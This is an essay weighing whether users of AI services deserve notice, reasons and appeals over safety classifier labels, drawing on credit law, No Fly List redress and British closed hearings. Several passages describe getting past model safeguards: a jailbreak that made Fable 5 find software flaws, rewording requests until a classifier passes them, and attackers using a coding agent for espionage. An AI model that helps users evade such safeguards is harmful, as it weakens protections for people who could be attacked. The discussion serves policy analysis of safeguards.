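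The argument that disputes make labels more accurate is stronger for mistakes about past events than for predictions, as it is with credit files. A user labelled a likely attacker might say that they own the server in question, but an attacker would say the same, so the claim is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

### A chance to answer

The dignity argument applies even when the label is correct. Calling someone dangerous or unstable is a judgement of them as a person, and respect requires giving them a chance to answer it. A company that acts on such a label therefore owes the user a hearing, even if the hearing would not change the outcome.

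Crawford and Schultz quote a 1951 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Felix Frankfurter, who warned against the "secret, one-sided determination of facts decisive of rights". The Attorney General had put organisations on a list of supposedly subversive groups without giving them a hearing. Like a danger label, the list expressed a suspicion about what its targets might do. But it was public and came from the government, so it could damage their reputations much more than a label that stays inside a company.

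The argument is also stronger for labels that judge a person, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, than for those that judge a piece of text, such as a block on one message about exploits. Crawford and Schultz would give people stronger rights when a judgement is more stigmatising or serious, which would favour the people the summaries describe.

It is less clear that an appeal makes people feel respected. In "At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants" (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in an online experiment on automated content moderation. None of the appeals made participants feel more in control or see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, to automated moderation itself and to how inconsistent the system seemed.

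A supporter of full rights could reply that people are owed a hearing even if it doesn't make them feel better. That is a reasonable answer to the dignity question, but it means companies can't count on an appeals form to win back users' trust.

### Safety and the company's own interests

The power argument is that users need to see the risk labels to hold an AI company to its stated purpose. The company decides what counts as a risk, and it sometimes benefits from the consequences of a label. If nobody outside can see the labels, the company can pursue its own interests while claiming to act for safety.

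Zarsky's *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* draws a similar concern from Citron and Pasquale's article, that secret scores let powerful organisations advance their own objectives while treating similar people differently. An AI company could save money by giving users it labels risky a smaller model, and could hinder competitors by restricting help with building language models. Anthropic's initially hidden limits on Fable 5's help with frontier model development are the clearest example of a safeguard that could serve both purposes.

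None of this proves that either company has used safety as a pretext, and competition gives both a reason not to. But outsiders can't tell from a notice about "account activity" whether safety was the real reason.

Crawford and Schultz compare the problem to the separation of powers, under which different parts of a government write the laws, enforce them and judge disputes. An AI company writes its usage policy, runs the classifier and decides complaints. Letting users see their labels would help a little, but each user would see only one case. Someone would have to compare thousands of accounts to find out whether a company labels heavy users more often when computing power is scarce. The separation-of-powers argument therefore supports independent audits at least as strongly as it supports individual rights.

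### Losing a tool that people need

The most familiar argument for due process is that the more people need something, the more protection they should have before they lose it. If assistants are becoming necessary for work and study, a company should not be able to restrict someone's access without a fair procedure.

Two Supreme Court decisions that Crawford and Schultz discuss show how people's need affects when they must be offered a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required New York City to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because they relied on the money for food, housing and medical care. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because those benefits didn't depend on financial need.

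Stewart applies similar reasoning to private companies, arguing that they owe procedural protection to people who rely heavily on their decisions and have few alternatives. Stewart's examples are jobs, credit, housing and the closure of online accounts. A freelance programmer who loses access to Codex in the middle of a contract might have a comparable claim, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays would find it harder to make one.

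Most risk labels also leave the user with some access. Crawford and Schultz cite Judge Henry Friendly's view that expulsion from public housing is more serious than a transfer to a smaller apartment. Closing an account resembles expulsion, while a fallback to Opus resembles the transfer. The user can also try another company, whereas a tenant expelled from public housing often has no alternative. For now, users' dependence on AI therefore justifies a full procedure mainly for account closures and long restrictions, and for people whose work requires the most capable models.

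### One safety summary under full rights

Suppose a novelist uses ChatGPT to draft a chapter in which the narrator plans to kill herself. A safety summary wrongly records that the user has expressed suicidal intent. A week later, the novelist asks about the effects of a sedative for another scene, and ChatGPT withholds the details and suggests a helpline.

Under full rights, OpenAI would have to tell the novelist that an earlier note had affected the answer, and show her the note and the passages it was based on. She could then reply that the narrator is a character and point to the rest of the manuscript. A human reviewer would read the conversation and explain the decision, including how far it relied on the automated judgement. If the note was wrong, OpenAI would delete it and any later label that depended on it.

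The procedure would also need a deadline. The 30 days that credit-reporting law allows would be too long, because OpenAI keeps safety summaries only for a limited time and the novelist's note might expire before anyone reviewed it. A deadline of a few days would be more useful but would require more reviewers.

OpenAI would need an audit trail too. For an automated classifier, the trail would have to include the text, the score, the threshold and the classifier's version, since a newer version might score the same text differently. Keeping this trail would reduce privacy. To let people contest notes about suicide, a company might have to keep their most sensitive conversations longer than it otherwise would.

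Some supporters would go further and let people test the system. Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", in which people change the input and see whether the decision changes, without learning how the system works inside. Citron and Pasquale suggest something similar for credit scores and cite a Canadian government website where would-be immigrants can see how learning French or earning a degree would affect their chances. The novelist could add a line that identifies the text as fiction and check whether ChatGPT still writes the note.

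The same tool would be risky with a hacking classifier, because an attacker could keep rewording a request until it passed. Stewart partly anticipates this problem by allowing only licensed representatives to run the tests in high-risk areas.

Few supporters would need to demand all of this for every label. If more serious decisions carry stronger rights, as Crawford and Schultz propose, a label on a single message might require only a notice and a category, much like what Anthropic already provides. Labels that follow a user from one conversation to the next would require the full procedure.

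### Who would use the procedure

Under a dispute procedure, the person who was wronged has to get the mistake fixed. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, support stronger remedies for people harmed by AI, but they point out that those people must find out that an AI system was involved, work out where to complain, collect evidence and respond to the decision. This work takes time, money and expertise, which marginalised people are especially likely to lack.

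The novelist would probably write a persuasive appeal. A teenager in distress or someone with poor English might not, even if their label was just as wrong. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the ability of elites to escape AI decisions that apply to everyone else, and warns that it breeds resentment. An appeals system that rewards confident writers could create a milder version of the same divide.

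Making disputes easier would answer part of this objection. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court held that a hearing must suit the capacities of the people being heard, and that written submissions were unrealistic for many welfare recipients. An AI company could let users explain a mistake by voice, in any language its models understand. It could also bear the burden of proof, so that a label about a past event lapses unless the company can support it.

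The other reply is that people who never complain can benefit when others do. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that individual challenges to government decisions can reveal systemic errors, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that correcting them can save money in the long run. Citron similarly argues that an expert's testimony about one child's lost Medicaid could expose a flaw in Colorado's software that affected thousands of other people. If the novelist shows that the summaries confuse characters with their authors, OpenAI could look for the same mistake in other writers' accounts.

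This benefit isn't automatic, because a company can correct one label without fixing the fault that caused it. To help users who don't dispute their labels, the right would have to require the company to search for similar cases after a successful dispute. Some problems would still go unnoticed. Stewart describes a case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could show this because it compared results across many applicants, while each rejected applicant knew only of their own rejection. This is a good reason to treat individual rights as an addition to oversight of the whole system, as Kaminski and Urban do.

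### Reasons that don't help

Companies could also comply with a right to an explanation without telling people anything useful. In Stewart's example, a person learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know the reason for the decision but can't check whether the score was right. A notice with the label "cyber" would leave the administrator in much the same position.

Stewart replies that an explanation removes only one of five obstacles. People also need evidence they can check, somewhere to take their complaint, clear standards for deciding it, and a remedy if they win. Human review also fails if the reviewer simply trusts the computer. Citron cites studies in which people who had been warned about this tendency examined a system's suggestions more critically, so she wants to train hearing officers and make them justify their reliance on software.

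These additions probably solve the novelist's problem, since she can point to the manuscript and a reviewer can see that the note is wrong. They don't help the administrator, whose label accurately describes the request, so a careful human reviewer who applied the same policy would let it stand.

The administrator needs a rule for who should win a dispute. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that individuals have a right to be treated as exceptions to rules derived from data. It points out that different scoring rules can approve or reject the same loan applicant, so a rejection partly reflects the lender's choice of rule. Anthropic's threshold is also a choice. An administrator who can prove who runs the server would have good grounds for an exception, but could count on winning only if Anthropic had agreed beforehand that such proof was enough.

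## The case for keeping safety labels internal

The administrator's problem comes from a rule, not from a mistake in a record. A company that wanted to keep its labels internal could therefore argue that it should publish what its classifiers block and answer criticism of those rules, but give no user a right to see, dispute or correct the label on a particular request or account. Two law professors make the most general argument for this position. Much of the rest of the case comes from Anthropic's explanations of its safeguards, which it wrote to defend them, not to oppose user rights.

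### Public rules and closed labels

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not stop. The list has four categories, two of which are for "dual use" tasks, which both attackers and defenders need.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
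| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

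Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, summarised the scheme as a decision to allow, monitor or block each request.

The administrator can find exploit development in the second row and understand why Fable didn't answer, without seeing a score. Anthropic also explains that the text of such a request can't show whether it is legitimate, because legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. Seeing the score wouldn't help the administrator prove either of these.

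Published rules also let outsiders test the classifier. A researcher could send Fable a thousand ordinary debugging tasks, which Anthropic lists as benign, and count how many are rerouted to a weaker model. That would reveal more about the classifier than any single appeal. But the test works only because Fable's fallbacks are visible, and it can't show whether an account's history contributed to a block. The low-risk category is also defined so loosely that nobody outside could establish that a particular block was an error.

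### What disclosure gives an attacker

The general argument for secrecy is that it makes gaming harder. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) note that decision-makers usually can't observe what they care about, such as whether a borrower will repay, so they rely on proxies. Gaming exploits the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure. Strapping a fitness tracker to a dog to please a health insurer is gaming, but exercising more is not, because the person really becomes healthier. An attacker who presents a request for malware as a classroom exercise is doing much the same as the person with the dog.

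Their example of drug couriers shows that a leaked profile helps the guilty more than the innocent. US police guidelines told officers to look for drivers with a single key on the keychain, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns this list can clean its cars and add some keys. Innocent drivers have little reason to bother, because a mistaken stop usually delays them only briefly. After the list leaks, the police catch fewer couriers, and a larger share of the people they stop are innocent.

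An access right could have the same effect on risk labels. The administrator might look at one label once, but a criminal group with fifty accounts could collect fifty sets of labels and compare them.

Correction rights also give people a chance to submit false facts. Bambauer and Zarsky think US law already guards against this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets lenders get reports from third parties instead of relying on what applicants say about themselves, and the Privacy Act of 1974 lets federal agencies refuse some corrections. An AI company, however, often has only the user's word that a correction is true.

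Some alternatives to secrecy are worse for users. Bambauer and Zarsky list other defences against gaming, such as collecting more data and relying on facts that people can't easily change, like their occupation or postcode. A company that had to disclose its labels might depend more on these defences. An amateur security researcher with no employer could then be worse off than under a secret classifier that used only the text.

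These arguments don't justify secrecy in every case. Bambauer and Zarsky decline to rank accuracy above autonomy, fairness or efficiency, and they consider some gaming legitimate protest. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained why it first hid Fable 5's limits on help with frontier model development. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. For harmless users, this is the best argument for secrecy, because fewer of them get labeled at all. But after the outcry, Anthropic called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised users a notice and a reason, though not the classifier's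 scores.

### One missed attacker and many weaker answers

A request-level label is a quick estimate of risk, not a finding that the user is dangerous. A company can be right to apply one even when the user is almost certainly harmless.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, *H* the harm if the model helps, and *c* the cost to a harmless user of getting a weaker answer. Blocking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

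*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*).

Suppose a weaker answer costs a harmless user $5 in lost time and a successful attack costs $5 million (both figures are invented). The company should then give the weaker answer whenever the chance that a request comes from an attacker is more than about one in a million. If the chance is one in a thousand, the weaker answer is clearly right, even though 999 of every 1,000 users who get it are harmless. Users can therefore prove that they are probably harmless without showing that the label is wrong.

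Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar approach. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are likely to be benign. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other capabilities widely.

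The possible harm is large. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate targets around the world with little human involvement. Such attackers connect many separate steps, so a request that looks routine may be part of something serious. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gives organisations that maintain critical software early access to its strongest cyber models. CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* reports that Anthropic estimated a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

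A gap in the safeguards can also hurt users whom no classifier has flagged. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent it. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality quickly enough, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone from 12 June until 1 July.

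However, the same episode shows a weakness in the argument from severity. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. The formula assumes that a block prevents the harm, but a block does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. If blocking prevented only one ten-thousandth of the expected damage, *H* would fall from $5 million to $500, and the break-even probability would rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

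Anthropic reasons this way about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

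By that standard, blocking a search for flaws that other models can find prevents little harm directly. Anthropic answers that the margin protects against errors and minor jailbreaks near the boundary, so even a successful bypass usually reaches only harmless material. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it restricts harmless users to protect against other people.

The severity of the possible harm is also a stronger reason to block a request than to keep the label secret. Anthropic tells users when Fable falls back, and the block still works. To justify hiding a label, a company has to show that disclosing it would meaningfully help attackers.

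### Age, distress and competitors

Vulnerability labels involve a different tradeoff because a missed case mainly endangers the user. That person may die, so a low threshold can still be justified, but a mistaken label may do more harm than a slightly worse answer would. Showing the novelist her safety summary would not help anyone attack a power grid, but similar disclosures could plausibly teach someone in crisis which phrases to avoid.

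A company can also reduce the harm from wrongly applied labels by making sure the responses they trigger are still useful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, to teach Claude to discuss self-harm carefully instead of refusing altogether.

The argument from severity is weaker for age labels. Teenagers have an obvious motive to pass as adults, so gaming the labels is a real concern, but missing one teenager rarely leads to harm comparable to a major cyberattack. The company therefore has less reason to accept mislabelling many adults, or to hide the labels from them.

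Restrictions that also protect a company from competitors are the hardest to defend on these grounds. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden limits on model development would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said the limits would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a passage from Fable's system card in which Anthropic expressed concern about speeding up AI development but admitted it was uncertain about the severity.

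Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), so that the company with the leading model would stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. His proposal has its own problems, since others could still use the model to catch up with the leader and overtake it. But it shows that a concern about the pace of AI doesn't automatically justify restricting customers.

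### Mild effects and lasting ones

Credit errors can leave people without a car or a home, while a fallback to another model usually gives them one somewhat worse answer. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback and that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

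Users probably vary a lot around this average. Someone who plans meals may never trigger a fallback, while a security engineer may trigger several a day. The 95% figure also comes from early data. After the Amazon report, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Users can also reverse mild effects only if they notice them. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", in which instructions can be added automatically to the system prompt, the background text that guides Claude's answers, when a classifier detects possible spam or malware. The same model may then give the user a different answer. The post doesn't mention telling the user, and someone who doesn't know about the change has no reason to rephrase the question or try another service. The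 argument from reversibility therefore supports telling users about a label, even if it doesn't support a formal dispute.

The case for keeping safety labels internal is much weaker for labels that last. To detect large-scale misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account. The resulting judgement draws on many conversations, so it is more than a momentary estimate, and it may lead Anthropic to issue a warning or, in severe cases, close the account.

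Anthropic has a good reason to protect the evidence in these cases. An influence operation can consist of posts that look harmless individually, and its operators would like to know which pattern gave them away. This is a reason to withhold the pattern, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should refuse to reconsider a closure.

### Reviewers' time and badly set classifiers

Appeals also require staff time. Suppose a service labels a million requests a day, users dispute 1% of the labels, and each dispute takes ten minutes to review. The company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers.

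Appeals involving hacking and biology would need expert reviewers, who are in short supply and would have less time to look for attackers. Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable's launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which covers applications from security professionals who want fewer restrictions, says that reviews for penetration testers are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

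This objection is much weaker for the most serious labels, because there are fewer of them. Anthropic based a study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if all of those users had appealed and each appeal had taken three hours, one or two people could have handled the work in a year. Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, so the full workload would be higher, but it had already summarized each of these accounts for the study.

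Another objection is that a successful dispute corrects one label but leaves the classifier unchanged. If a new classifier flags ordinary debugging, a programmer who wins a dispute will probably trigger it again with the next bug. Recalibrating the classifier helps every programmer, including those who never complain. To find out what needs adjusting, the company could have experts check a random sample of flagged requests. This would measure the classifier's errors more accurately than complaints would, because the people who complain aren't typical and some of them are attackers.

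This is the strongest argument against individual disputes over request-level labels. But recalibration won't help someone whose account was used by an intruder, or a novelist described in her safety summary as if she were her narrator. Those errors are in individual records, which someone has to review.

It also leaves the company to decide how many false positives are acceptable. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable a large safety margin, so many of the people it affects need a policy change rather than a technical fix.

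### A company's choice of customers

Finally, an AI company can argue that it should be free to choose whom it serves and how. Bambauer and Zarsky note that US law rarely interferes with private decisions about hiring or credit, even random or sentimental ones, unless they are based on prohibited grounds such as race. The usual theory is that companies that choose badly will lose out to competitors. Even Interconnects, which strongly criticised Anthropic's hidden safeguard, called the company's visible cyber and biology filters "definitely within its power".

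Users may benefit when companies can decide whom to restrict. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, but limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. If the law made it difficult to restrict suspicious users, a company might respond by releasing its best models to fewer people. The administrator would then lose all access to Fable, rather than only its help with exploits.

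But legislators limit the freedom to choose customers when people can't reasonably do without a service. The Affordable Care Act, for example, stopped American health insurers from charging sick people more by making them offer plans at a uniform price within each area. Bambauer and Zarsky also accept that policymakers may rightly worry about arbitrary private decisions when the consequences are serious, as with jobs and credit.

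Penetration testers already have few strong models to choose from, and those models may become more alike in what they block. Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and wants it to guide how developers respond to new jailbreaks. The scale rates techniques, not users, but companies that tighten their classifiers in response to the same discoveries may end up blocking the same harmless requests. A tester blocked by one company would then gain little by switching to another.

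## The case for review without full disclosure

A penetration tester who can't escape a mistaken label by switching companies needs some way to contest it. But showing the tester all of the company's evidence could help attackers. Under a middle view, someone who can read the whole file reviews the label, and the tester learns enough to respond. The tester also gets stronger rights the longer the label lasts and the more it restricts.

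Some supporters of fuller rights accept closed review for sensitive evidence, as Citron and Pasquale do for trade secrets. Governments have used closed review for years, with mixed results.

### How much procedure a label deserves

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a disability-benefits case: what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes that an extra safeguard would prevent, and how much that safeguard would burden the government, including any harm to security. The test doesn't bind private companies, but it is a sensible way to sort risk labels by how much review they warrant.

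Some of it fits into a formula. Let *e* be the chance that a label is wrong, *s* the chance that a review would correct a wrong label, *L* the loss that a correction would still prevent, and *k* the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile when

*e* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose one label in ten is wrong, a review corrects half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $20 (all the figures are invented). Reviewing a fallback that costs the user $5 would save 25 cents on average, so nobody should review it individually. Reviewing an account-level label that will cost a freelancer $600 over the next three weeks would save $30 on average, and reviewing a closure that costs $6,000 in lost work would save $300, so both reviews would save more than they cost.

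The formula leaves out the dignity argument, which favours giving people a reply even when the benefits of a review wouldn't justify the effort. It also separates the decision to review a label, which should depend on how much the user loses, from the decision about how much evidence to show the user, which should depend on the danger of disclosure.

### Redress for people on the No Fly List

The US government's terrorist watchlist holds more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. People on the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, can't board flights to, from, within or over the United States. A listing is a prediction, much like a risk label. Officials need only a "reasonable suspicion" that someone poses a threat of terrorism, so they can list a person who is probably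 harmless.

Before 2015, a traveller turned away by an airline could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. If the traveller's details matched or nearly matched a watchlist entry, the department passed the complaint to the Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI-run office that keeps the list. The center checked whether it had the right person and consulted the agency that had nominated them for the list. The traveller then received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. Travellers who went to court fared little better, because the government showed its evidence only to the judge.

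Thirteen Americans, several of them military veterans, challenged this procedure. One was Ayman Latif, a former Marine who couldn't fly home from Egypt in 2010. He lost $899 a month in disability benefits because he couldn't attend the required evaluations.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), called the procedure "wholly ineffective" and ruled that it violated due process. The government had argued that judges could catch mistakes because they saw the whole file. The court answered that the file was one-sided, because it contained what officials had collected and travellers couldn't add useful evidence without knowing what the officials suspected. This is a serious problem for any closed review, because a reviewer can't tell what is missing from a file by reading it.

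The court also described how an official put a student named Ibrahim on the No Fly List by mistake in 2004. The government took her off the list soon afterwards but didn't discover the mistake until 2013. In the meantime it revoked her student visa and refused her a new one, and someone wrote "Terrorist" by hand on the refusal letter. Deleting a label therefore isn't enough if other decisions already depend on it.

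The court suggested that the government give travellers an unclassified summary of the reasons, or show the classified reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. It didn't order the government to open its files, and it left the details to the government. The government could still withhold everything in some cases, if it justified each one and a court could check the justification.

Under a procedure the government introduced in 2015, a US traveller who is refused boarding and complains learns whether they are on the No Fly List. If they ask for more, they receive a second letter that names the criterion they met and may summarise the evidence. They can then respond. The Terrorist Screening Center recommends a decision, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes the final one, which the traveller can challenge in court.

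Four of the original plaintiffs stayed on the list and argued that this was still unfair. Three had received fairly detailed summaries, which alleged, for example, that one of them had trained with militants in Somalia. The government told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen.

The government won *Kashem v. Barr*, but Judge Fisher (2019) wrote for the federal appeals court that people on the No Fly List are presumptively entitled to all the reasons and the underlying evidence. The government can withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and if it would be unsafe either to provide a summary or to show the reason to a lawyer with security clearance. It must also tell the reviewing court what it withheld and why nothing less drastic would work. After reading the classified files, the judges decided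 that the government had met this standard or that any failure had made no difference to the result. In a statement on the ruling, the ACLU (2019), which represented the four men, pointed out that they had never been charged with a crime and had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

The three summaries helped the men respond because they concerned events the men knew about. One man could deny specific allegations about his time in Somalia. The man who had gone to Yemen could only guess which part of his trip had caused concern, so he had little chance to tell the reviewer anything useful, even though the reviewer saw everything.

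GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, covers roughly 20,000 complaints about travel screening that US citizens and residents filed between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. The government removed 88 of them from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive part of it, and found that another 21 had never been on it. It changed nothing for the other 171.

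About 41% of these complaints led to a correction or some relief, although the first stage of the procedure gives people no reasons. This suggests that a complaint can help just by making someone reread the file. The 41% were not necessarily all mistakes, because the government also removes people whose circumstances have changed. No one outside the government knows how many of the 171 should have been removed.

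The stage at which people can ask for reasons has produced far fewer results. Nine people used it in the same period. One moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. The agencies had no overall deadlines for handling complaints, and GAO recommended that they set some.

The effect of this openness on security is harder to judge. The government still generally refuses to confirm who is on the watchlist, because people who know they are on it might change their behaviour or destroy evidence. But for more than a decade it has confirmed No Fly status to Americans who complain, and it still uses the list. Someone who has been turned away at the gate already has a good idea of their status, so confirming it probably reveals little.

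### Bank reports that customers may not see

Secrecy is much stricter in banking. Suppose a café owner deposits about $9,000 in cash every Friday. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so an analyst may suspect that she is splitting up her deposits to avoid a report. The bank can ask where the cash comes from, and she can show her till receipts. If the analyst is still suspicious, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's financial crime unit, generally within 30 days of noticing the problem.

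The bank is not allowed to tell the owner about the report, and federal law protects the bank from civil claims for filing it. She can't see the report, dispute it or have it corrected. She may never learn that it exists, so it is impossible to say how often such reports are wrong about people like her.

The secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the deposits themselves. The owner can therefore explain her deposits without learning whether the bank has reported them. An AI company could similarly ask a user to explain flagged work before deciding what to do, without showing the user its classifier scores.

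British law also limits how long the secrecy can hold up a payment. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to make it. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

A customer can sometimes make a bank justify a secret suspicion in court. Jayesh Shah sued HSBC's private bank in London over delays to payments in 2006 and 2007, which he blamed for losses of more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that the bank might have to prove at trial that its staff had really been suspicious. In 2012, more than five years after the first delay, the High Court accepted that they had been and dismissed his claim.

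The comparison supports secrecy mainly when an AI company reports somebody to the police. The report about the café owner alerts investigators but doesn't restrict her account, so she loses little while it stays secret. A risk label exists to change the service a user receives, and once it does, the user has a much stronger claim to know about it.

### Special advocates in British courts

In a British closed hearing, the person whose case it is has to leave the room, but a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate stays to argue for them. The special advocate can read the government's secret evidence.

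The government first asks the judge to allow secret evidence. If the judge agrees, the special advocate reads the evidence and argues that the government should disclose more of it. The claimant may then receive edited documents or a short summary, called a gist. At the hearing, the special advocate challenges the evidence that remains secret while the claimant waits outside. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and a closed one for those with clearance. After reading the secret evidence, the special advocate generally can't discuss the case with the claimant without permission, so if a secret document places the claimant in Birmingham on a certain day, the advocate can't simply ask the claimant where they were.

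Parliament extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Before that, the government could keep sensitive evidence out of a trial, but then neither side could use it. A person with a good claim could lose because the proof was secret, and the government might have to settle a bad claim because it couldn't present its defence. In 2012 the judge Sir Duncan Ouseley had to decide whether some citizenship and exclusion cases could be tried fairly without a closed hearing. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2013) told Parliament that Ouseley had called such a hearing "the only realistic alternative to the Claimants simply losing".

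Ouseley later reviewed the Act's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that almost all the cases with closed hearings would have collapsed or settled without them. Both sides sometimes won. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, for example, won an appeal over British arms exports to Saudi Arabia because secret documents undermined the government's case. Its lawyer, Martin Chamberlain, thought the claim would probably have failed without those documents.

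Chamberlain had earlier compared closed hearings to Kafka's *The Trial*, in a newspaper article that the Society of Conservative Lawyers quotes. He could reasonably hold both views, because a closed hearing can be unfair and still give a claimant a better chance than a trial that leaves out the evidence altogether.

The special advocates who responded to Ouseley's review similarly said that such a hearing can never be fair, only less unfair than the alternative. They also lacked staff and training, and the hearings took considerably longer than ordinary ones. Judges must keep checking whether each closed procedure is still justified, but no judge had ever revoked one. Ouseley, who had already found closed hearings necessary as a judge, concluded that the Act was broadly working but needed many changes.

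British law also sets a minimum for disclosure in some of the most serious cases. In 2009 the House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects without a trial. It held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If the government won't disclose that much, it can't rely on the secret allegation. I think this rule is the most useful thing an AI company could borrow, because it would let the company keep its secrets but require it to drop any label that rested entirely on them.

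### A procedure in three tiers

These precedents suggest a procedure that gives users more as the label takes more from them. The exact deadlines below are judgement calls.

| | Single fallback | Persistent account-level label | Closed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Immediate, naming the model that answered | When the label first changes a response, saying what it changes and when it ends | On closure, with a way to download saved work |
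| Reasons | A category, such as "cyber" | The category, the dates and the user's own messages that mattered most, or a summary of them | The rule, the dates and a summary specific enough to answer |
| Evidence from the user | A reworded request or a line of context | A written explanation and documents | The same, plus a call if the decision depends on whether the user is truthful |
| Reviewer | Nobody for the single request; experts check a random sample | A trained employee who didn't apply the label and can read the whole file | A senior employee, then an outside reviewer who can read the whole file and reopen the account |
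| Deadline | None | 7 days | 7 days, then 21 more for the outside reviewer |
| Expiry | End of the conversation | 30 days, unless new conduct justifies a new label | A fresh review after one year; permanent only for the gravest violations |

The first tier adds a protection to Anthropic's existing fallback notices. A fallback shouldn't count towards an account-level label until someone has checked it. Otherwise, twenty false positives from the classifier on the same harmless project could look like twenty violations.

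In the second tier, users would see their own messages, since they already know what they wrote, but the company would keep secret the score, the threshold and any pattern that links different accounts. Users could often tell at once if they hadn't written the flagged text. The 30-day limit makes the company responsible for finding new evidence, and only behaviour that would cross the ordinary threshold should count. If the company misses its seven-day deadline, the label should lapse unless a senior employee records a reason to extend it once.

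The third tier uses the minimum from the control-order case. If the company closes an account because its activity matches that of a known hacking group, the company might tell the user that it suspects coordinated activity on certain dates, without saying how it found the connection. If even that would reveal too much, an independent advocate should read the file and argue for the user. If the user still knows too little to give the advocate any useful information, the company should have to drop that reason or rely on others. The outside reviewer could resemble the European bodies that already settle disputes between users and online platforms.

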